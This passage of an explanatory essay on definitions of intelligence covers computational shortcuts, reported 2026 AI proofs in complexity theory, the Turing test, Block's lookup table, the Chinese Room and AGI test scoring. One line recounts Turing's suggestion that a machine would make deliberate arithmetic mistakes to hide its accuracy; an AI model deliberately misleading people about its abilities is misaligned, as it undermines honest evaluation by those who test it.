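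From a random starting row, Rule 90 looks about as disorderly as Rule 30, but its later rows can still be calculated without computing the rows in between. For example, a cell in row 1,000 is black if an odd number of 64 particular cells in the starting row are black. Someone who did not know this could easily think the process was irreducible. If Wolfram's defenders reply that Rule 90 must have been simple all along, then no discovery could count against the principle.

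### Proofs that no large shortcut exists

Computer scientists can prove that some problems have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the basic result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. For practically any limit on running time, there are problems that a computer can solve in somewhat more time but not within the limit. For example, some problems that can be solved in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time by any method.

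The proof uses the task of reading a program of length n, running it on its own text for up to n³ steps, and giving the opposite of its answer. A computer can do this in little more than n³ steps by simulating the program. Suppose a program did the same task in only n² steps. Given its own text, it would finish well within the limit. The correct answer would then be the opposite of the one it gave, so no such program can exist.

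Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used the theorem in 1981 to show that no polynomial-time method can always tell who will win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board. Such proofs are about the hardest cases, and many positions are easy. The theorem doesn't settle whether Rule 30 has a shortcut.

For thousands of practical problems, such as timetabling and route planning, it is only a conjecture that no large shortcut exists. These problems belong to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Scott Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* includes this informal version of the question of whether P equals NP: is brute-force search ever essentially the best method? Most experts believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If the two are equal, the universal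 solver from the previous section already finds solutions to all these problems in polynomial time, though with an enormous constant factor.

The determinant of a 2-by-2 table of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination, a standard technique, finds the determinant in fewer than 2,000 operations, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that none exists. In November 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 70-page proof of his conjecture, and software checked a formal version of it step by step, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The theorem states that if a method computes the permanent using only additions and multiplications, the number of operations must grow faster than any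 polynomial in the size of the table.

This problem also has a pocket of reducibility. Changing a minus sign to a plus changes a sum of whole numbers by an even amount, so the permanent is odd exactly when the determinant is. The fast method for computing the determinant can therefore be used to find whether the permanent is odd or even.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, AI had found a shortcut for 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. Most experts had thought this shortcut impossible. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets all the conditions.

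Brute force tries up to 2ⁿ combinations of values to solve a 3-SAT problem with n variables. The best method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 4 × 10¹¹, but the work still grows exponentially with n.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that researchers may keep lowering the figure of 1.307 but can never get it below some fixed number greater than 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The 1.307 method corresponds to c = 0.386. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) overstated the hypothesis by saying it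 means that computers must try nearly every possible answer. Existing methods already skip almost all of them.

An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables, would refute the hypothesis. Here o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n, so for any positive c, however small, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model found such an algorithm on 16 October 2026. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI checked the proof the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper but still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October.

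Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

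Both algorithms do more than the refutation required, because they count all the solutions instead of just finding out whether one exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent per variable shrinks only as fast as log log n / √log n, which is extremely slow.

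Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm converts the formula into a set of tables in which every two tables share a string of bits. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible values of the shared bits, and checking that the tables agree on them takes the most computation. The algorithm replaces these checks with a sum of positive and negative terms that has exactly the same total. Each term takes little computation if the algorithm processes the tables in the right order. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure.

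Each round of this procedure divides the cost per shared bit by √2 but requires squaring the number of tables. Two rounds therefore halve the cost and raise the number of tables to the fourth power. Starting from 16 tables, the first halving needs 65,536 tables, the second about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the third about 10⁷⁷.

For this reason the algorithm is useless in practice. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's version beats the best older methods only above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. His improvements lower this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), still a number with 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm is brute force below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

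### What the refutation changed

Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need to be re-examined, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Brunner and colleagues think the damage is much smaller. In 1990 Harry Hunt and Stearns, who helped prove the time hierarchy theorem, had proposed a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out algorithms whose exponent is n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent eventually exceeds all of these. Brunner and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, many of the old results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. A problem that seemed to need about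 2ⁿ steps would still need more than 2^(n^0.99).

Some results changed completely. The Cluster Editing problem asks whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Other researchers soon refuted this, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, and the conjecture turns out to be true.

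The shortcut does not carry over to every problem. It works for choosing the smallest set of junctions that touches every road in a network. But if the chosen junctions must also form a connected group, the obvious translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables instead of n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle for a list of problems, because the saving is too small to make up for the extra variables.

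Much of the evidence for the hypothesis had been that nobody could find a much faster method than brute force. *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) says that more than 50 years of work had barely improved on brute force, and calls it a reasonable conjecture that such methods were close to the best possible. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) describes a related hypothesis, which researchers had based on all known approaches giving the same limited saving. Ryan Williams of MIT had also long doubted the original hypothesis, and told AFP he felt vindicated.

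Rule 30 and the problems in NP may therefore have shortcuts that nobody has discovered yet, but proofs rule out shortcuts for the permanent and for chess on large boards. A shortcut can also exist but be useless for problems of any practical size. Majdoddin proves that, at least in a simplified model of the computation required, a broad class of algorithms built like Anthropic's cannot beat the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

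Whether this discovery counts as intelligence depends on which shortcut definition is used. Under Yampolskiy's, intelligence consists of designing algorithms more efficient than brute force, and the models did that where people had failed for decades. The algorithm itself would add nothing to a measure based on the time a system saves on actual problems, because nobody will ever have a problem large enough for it to save time.

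Impagliazzo would have preferred that a human had found the result. He told AFP that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them to the solution, and that this thinking is often more valuable than the solution itself.

### Concepts for larger minds

In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram explores the idea that if the world contains far more pockets of reducibility than people have found, a larger mind might be able to use more of them. He thinks of a concept as a way to use one pocket. The word "rock" covers countless objects that look different, and a person who recognises a rock can predict a good deal about it without examining every detail. Human languages each have roughly 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a brain with many more neurons might work with millions of concepts.

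Wolfram's evidence comes from neural networks. When researchers record a network's internal activity for many inputs, the patterns often form clusters. Wolfram calls these clusters "emergent concepts" and says that even today's networks can easily have millions, most of which correspond to no existing word. Researchers have observed the clusters, but calling them concepts is an interpretation. Wolfram asks whether they are useful in general or only "incidental examples of compression" that matter at one place in one network. Krakauer and colleagues would count only the generally useful ones towards intelligence.

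The essay also argues that if the world is computationally irreducible, no finite set of concepts can describe it completely, and there will always be new ones to find. This follows from Wolfram's principle, so the argument depends on that principle being true.

He presents the link between brain size and vocabulary as a question, and it is speculation. He points out that people invent words for what they want to talk about and could name every pattern of clouds if they wanted to. Biologists have named more than a million species with ordinary human brains, by dividing the work among specialists and writing the names down. Abstraction also keeps vocabularies small, since one phrase such as "big cats" can replace several others. A larger mind that was better at abstraction might need fewer concepts to do the same job.

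Wolfram leaves open whether people could understand such a mind, though he considers them better placed to do so than a cat is to understand algebra. The mind's activity might look to them like the irreducible processes of nature, with no pattern they could follow. But a mind that uses pockets of reducibility must have some regularity in its behavior, and he thinks the general theory of computation may give people a way to describe it.

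If people lacked a word for a concept, a larger mind could coin one and define it. The limits of human working memory might be harder to get around. Wolfram puts the limit at about five to seven items, which restricts how deeply nested a sentence people can follow. If a definition required a reader to keep fifty things in mind at once, it might be correct and still make sense to nobody, unless someone could break it into smaller steps, as mathematicians do with long proofs.

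## Thought experiments about lookup tables and rule-followers

A formula and a lookup table can give exactly the same answers. They are equally intelligent if only behaviour matters, but one may be intelligent and the other not if the method and the resources it uses also matter. Since 1950, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this using imaginary machines, some of them too large to fit in the universe.

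### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought answering the question from the ordinary meanings of its words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

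Typing prevents looks and voices from affecting the contest, while the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The answer given for the sum, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

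Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would fail his imitation game. He called this objection "very strong", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. So he treated passing as sufficient to show intelligence, but not as necessary for it.

In his main argument, Turing answers the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People normally assume that everyone thinks, and they find out what others understand by questioning them. An oral examiner can tell by questioning whether a student understands a subject or has learnt the answers by rote. Turing imagined a machine defending a line of its own sonnet. When the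 examiner suggests "a winter's day" in place of "a summer's day", the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep giving such answers. He thought the phrase better suited to a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that works entirely from prepared answers. He first made the behavioural definition harder to attack by removing the judge's opinion from it, because human judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block's version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply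 sensibly to anything anyone might type.

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints its second line. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), adds that the table would have to store pauses as well, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

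Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he says the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because it only searches a list. It lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like people but had a quite different psychology, so the processing need not be human.

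McDermott doubts that the table is obviously stupid. If scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, automatic rules could replace its computations with stored results until only a table remained, and nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit this optimised version with them. However, the conversion would require computing the original program's replies to every possible conversation. Any thinking could have happened during the conversion, with the table only replaying the results.

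### The Chinese Room

Block's argument targets one very simple kind of program. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), tried to show that no program is enough for understanding. He was responding to researchers at Yale whose software answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people say no when asked whether he ate it, although the story doesn't mention it, and the software could draw similar conclusions.

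Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back by matching symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are a story and some questions about it. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either. Understanding here means knowing what the words mean, which requires less than being able to explain why something is so.

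According to the systems reply, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the scrap paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders reply that his head would then contain two systems, one for each language. Searle objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

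His answer assumes that a system inside a person can't understand anything the person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that challenges this assumption. In it, each neuron in an English speaker's brain is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. This wouldn't mean that the speaker understood Chinese, or failed to understand English. A system and its parts can differ in what they understand, so the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't by itself show that the system doesn't understand it.

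Searle thinks the size and efficiency of the program are irrelevant. In a letter that the philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the man and his bits of paper are no different from the man alone, "no matter how big the program". He believes that understanding comes from the brain's causal powers, and that only a machine with equivalent powers could understand.

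### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), argues that the Chinese Room argument depends on what is in the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese conversation would contain, he replaces it with one for arithmetic. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and uses the book to find each total.

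Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, continues this way through the twentieth number, and copies out the total printed there. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding. But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. He puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, though common estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰. Even with his higher figure, every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals. An incomplete table wouldn't help either, because one with 10²⁰ entries would contain a randomly chosen list with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

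Book B is a pamphlet that contains four procedures and a table of single-digit sums, from 0 + 0 = 00 to 9 + 9 = 18.

1. Look up the sum of two digits in the table.
2. Add one digit to a three-digit number by using procedure 1 three times. To add 7 to 058, look up 7 + 8 = 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1. Then look up 1 + 5 = 06 and 0 + 0 = 00, which gives 065.
3. Go down a column of twenty digits, adding each one to a running total with procedure 2.
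4. Start with the rightmost column, write down the last digit of its total and carry the rest to the next column. Do the same for all ten columns, and write out the last total in full.

Three digits are always enough for the running total, because twenty digits and a carry never add up to more than 199. The whole calculation takes 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 look-ups. Levesque says someone who memorises Book B has learnt to add.

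He also considers two books in between. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, with a table of 10,000 sums. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and the person uses the device to keep a running total.

| Book | Entries stored | Entries read to add one list | Levesque's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 | Not adding |
| C | 10²⁰ | About 20, plus work on the carries | Adding |
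| D | 10,000 | About 300 | Adding |
| B | 100 | 600 | Adding |

Levesque's reason for these verdicts is that Books B, C and D need perhaps one more page to work for lists of any length, whereas Book A would have to be ten billion times larger to handle one extra number. The size of the table does not explain the verdicts, because Book C's table is enormous too. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone who used Book C's table once would be looking up the answer, not adding.

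He concludes that any book small enough to exist must break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looked. He compares this to multiplication, where a method from 1962 looks quite unlike the school method but is still multiplication. For two n-digit numbers, the school method takes about n² operations and the 1962 method takes about n^1.585, which for numbers of 1,024 digits is some 59,000 operations instead of a million.

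Levesque's conclusion about Chinese is less secure. He argues by analogy that if nobody can fake sums of this size, it is absurd to suppose that someone could fake unlimited conversation, which is far more complex. He also allows that someone could use Book B without knowing it was about numbers, for instance if unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Searle could reply that this person has a skill but doesn't know what the symbols mean. The Summation Room shows that a workable book must contain a method, but not that its user understands the method. People could likewise check every step of an AI's work without understanding what the steps mean.

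### Whether an impossible machine can refute a definition

Block knew that his table was too big. He supposed that 10¹⁵ different twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour of conversation takes about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark would shrink the table, but if the questioner types half the sentences, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Shieber (2014) calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that, given the physical limits on storing and sending information, such a machine could keep talking for a few seconds at most. He summarises this result in the blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

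Block replies that a definition is a claim about a concept, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. He argues that human psychology could be the same in a universe where gravity followed an inverse cube law. In his view, how densely matter can store information is likewise a fact about physics, not intelligence. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot respond that Turing never offered a definition. They say he only needed it to be true that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks.

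This reply seems right about Turing. Block's table is a good objection to defining intelligence as sensible conversation, but it hardly weakens sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence, because a machine that talks sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone asks it, cannot be a lookup table in a universe like this one. Shieber similarly argues that a Turing test can reveal that a machine meets the extra conditions critics want to add to behaviour.

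Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives a general reason to consider the time and memory a computation needs. He argues that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth is so large that it is a difference in kind, like that between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Philosophers might reasonably ignore a smaller difference, such as that between 10 seconds and 20. He applies this to the physicist Roger Penrose's claim that no computer can do everything a human mind can. If two people never exchange more than, say, 10²⁰ bits, a finite table could in principle hold every reply one of them would ever give. Anyone who thinks that computers can't pass a Turing test must therefore show that passing takes too many resources, because computability alone doesn't rule it out.

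Aaronson also describes how critics of Searle use the same distinction. They argue that if a compact program could converse for hours, the natural explanation would be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, whereas a giant table needs no such explanation. If the critics are right, two programs with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have a mind because one of them is efficient. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it.

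Dennett had suggested a similar amendment to Block, that sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also argued that if a system only has to postpone the explosion for the length of a test, some version of his lookup table might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may only postpone it too.

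Shieber's few seconds make the first half of this dilemma much less serious. The second half is a real difficulty for any definition based on growth rates, because people have only finite conversations. The new 3-SAT algorithms show the converse problem, since their running time grows more slowly than any exponential but they are useless at every practical size. A limit on the resources a system actually uses avoids both difficulties, because it can admit the human brain and still exclude Block's table, which is too large to fit inside the universe.

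Such a limit may not exclude another of Block's examples, an imagined computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It need not do an exponential search, because it solves the same equations again and again. Block thinks the machine would be imitating philosophy rather than doing it, though he admits his case for this is incomplete. Under a shortcut definition, the machine would at least rank very low, because it tracks more than 10²⁷ atoms to answer questions that a brain answers with about 10¹¹ neurons.

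### The lookup table as a perfect shortcut

The same table is a problem for shortcut definitions. Book A gives a total after reading one entry, while Book B needs 600. A definition that counts only the steps taken when someone asks a question therefore ranks Book A highest, although it contains no method. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, say that such a program feels like cheating, because somebody did all the computation beforehand.

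Achille and Soatto's speed-up has this weakness when applied to a single problem. A machine that has stored a lock's 20-digit binary code opens the lock at once. Its speed-up is 2²⁰, the highest possible for that lock, and the work of obtaining the code doesn't count. Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency also leaves out the work of acquiring a method. Krakauer and colleagues avoid the objection because a table has no summaries or analogies to apply to a new problem.

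Banning tables would be the wrong solution, because people use them when they calculate. Šekrst and Skansi describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by first finding 771 × 8 = 6,168, then adding a zero to make 61,680, and finally adding 771 to get 62,451. The child knows 7 × 8 by heart, which is a small lookup table, and combines it with a method. The definition needs some way to distinguish this combination from Book A.

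Reading an entry counts as one step only if the entry can be reached quickly. Even if each entry in Book A took up no more room than an atom, light would need more than 10⁴⁰ years to cross a cube that held them all. Very large tables are therefore slow to use. But Book C's table of 10²⁰ sums could conceivably exist, and looking up a sum in it would be faster than any child's addition.

A shortcut definition that counts memory as well as time clearly ranks Book A, the giant table, last, as it should. Its ranking of the sensible methods, though, depends on an arbitrary choice about how much memory is worth how much time. Suppose the score is entries stored multiplied by entries read, and the lowest score wins. Book B then scores 60,000 and Book D 3 million. But Levesque points out that binary addition needs a table of only four sums, and with about 4,000 look-ups that method scores 16,000 and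 beats Book B. If entries stored and entries read are added instead, Book B wins with 700 against about 4,000.

Description length barely distinguishes Book A from Book B, because it ignores running time. Book A is enormous, but a program only a few lines longer than Book B could generate it by applying Book B's method to every possible list and printing the totals. Similarly, a table of conversations generated from a compact model of Aunt Bertha would have a description almost as short as the model's. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that the program itself must be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress information about the world. This requirement excludes the table, but only because it measures the program as stored, which is another way of counting memory.

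The remaining option is to count the work of building the table. If each entry of Book A takes 600 look-ups to calculate, the table saves work overall only after about 10²⁰⁰ sums. As a rough rule, a table has to answer about as many questions as it has entries before it saves work. A child's multiplication table does so within weeks. This is why it makes sense to memorise that table but not Book A, even for someone with unlimited memory.

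Block's accidental table is a difficulty here because no work went into building it. One possible reply uses Achille and Soatto's proper time, which is larger for less likely successes, so a table that arose by chance would have an extremely large one. But the same would be true of a brain that formed by chance and was identical to a living person's. Its processing would be as rich as anyone's, so Block would presumably call it intelligent. Counting a system's history would also mean counting the evolution of people's brains against them. To judge the system itself, it is better to count the time and memory it uses now, and to count the resources used to build it only when judging whether the method was worth acquiring.

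### Verdicts on intelligence and the question of consciousness

Both families contain definitions that accept Block's table and definitions that reject it.

| Case | Human behaviour as the standard | Human thought process as the standard | Steps when answering | Time and memory together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's conversation table | Intelligent | Not intelligent | Highest | Lowest |
| Chinese Room with a book of workable size | Intelligent | Depends on the rules in the book | Below the table | Far above the table |
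| Person using Book B | Adds correctly | Close to the school method | Below Book A | Far above Book A |
| Particle-by-particle simulation of a person | Intelligent | Disputed | Very low | Low, but above the table |

None of these verdicts settles whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences. We would need a further theory to infer experience from the resources a system uses, such as its number of steps or stored entries, or from a transcript of its behaviour. Comparing a machine's processing with a person's comes closer to answering the question, but we would still need to know which features of human processing matter for experience.

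Intelligence and consciousness may also exist without each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a program might understand language without being conscious, while a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Searle later presented the Chinese Room as an argument about consciousness, but the encyclopedia points out that the original version doesn't directly support this. It also describes a much older thought experiment by Gottfried Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. The same would be true of an enlarged brain, so failing to see experience among the parts is weak evidence that it isn't there. Turing agreed that there was a mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before answering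 his question about machines.

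## Surveys and tests that take human abilities as the standard

Block and Searle relied on their readers' sense of when the word "intelligent" fits. Surveys can check how widely people share that sense.

### What people mean by "intelligence"

For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1981), the psychologist Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked people in a library, a supermarket and a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence. When other members of the public rated these behaviours, the ratings fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included admitting mistakes.

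Psychologists put more weight on reasoning. In *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman (1987) asked 661 experts, mostly in psychology and education, which abilities on a list were important elements of intelligence. Nearly all chose abstract reasoning, problem solving and the capacity to acquire knowledge. About 80% chose memory and 72% chose mental speed.

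In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers similar questions between November 2024 and January 2025. Many of the respondents worked on language technology, and others worked in fields such as machine learning and neuroscience. Respondents selected the criteria that mattered for their own use of the word "intelligence", and then the criteria they thought current language models lacked.

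| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
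| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current language models were intelligent, and 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. Students agreed most often that current models were intelligent, at 56%, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Respondents also marked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, and language models ranked between ants and amoebas. These opinions are about the models of 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

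The answers also depend on the options offered. None of the ten criteria mentions saving time or computation, so the survey cannot show whether AI researchers care about either. The psychologists had mental speed on their list, and most chose it. Some respondents may have answered hastily, since 47% did not mark a body as something language models lack. Respondents were mostly academics in Europe and North America who were interested enough to volunteer, and 86 people started the survey without finishing it.

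Surveys like these can show how a group uses a word, which is relevant to Carnap's requirement that a definition stay close to ordinary usage. Their results count against any definition that ignores how a system copes with new situations. But a majority cannot settle whether a definition is exact or useful for research, just as a poll of sailors could not have settled whether to classify whales as fish. People can also agree on criteria without having a way to measure them. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 62% said that no adequate test of intelligence exists. The most popular test was one of generalisation, which 37% accepted.

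### Turning human abilities into a test

Psychologists who build intelligence tests give many tasks to large numbers of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know many facts, and people who can picture a rotated shape tend to be good at folding a flat pattern into a cube in their heads. A statistical method called factor analysis groups the tasks whose scores vary together, and psychologists treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability.

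The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges these abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and the top level is general intelligence. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to build a test for machines in *A Definition of AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many rival definitions. Theirs requires an AI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and divided each into narrower tasks.

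In one reasoning question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that. Another task is to use feedback on each guess to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. To test long-term memory, a user might ask what the system talked about with somebody the day before.

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
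|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals. A score of 100% is also a demanding standard, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. It requires proficiency in everything tested, which many people with degrees lack.

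Both sets of scores are now out of date, though the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed no newer model in August 2026. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, outscored people on two kinds of question in a different test. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out where objects will be after a movement. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about relative position, against 87% for people, and 86% of questions about which objects lay near one another, against 71%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

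A single score for vision would still hide differences between visual abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or joint first in 14 of them, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it at perceiving colour. Before the benchmark included Astra, eight models each tried every question three times, and all eight failed the same 16% of questions on every attempt.

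### How the scoring rule changes the result

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A low score reduces the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, much more, and a single zero makes it zero.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 81% on all ten abilities | 81% | 81% |
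| 90% on nine, 10% on one | 82% | 72% |
| 90% on nine, 1% on one | 81% | 57% |
| 90% on nine, 0% on one | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |

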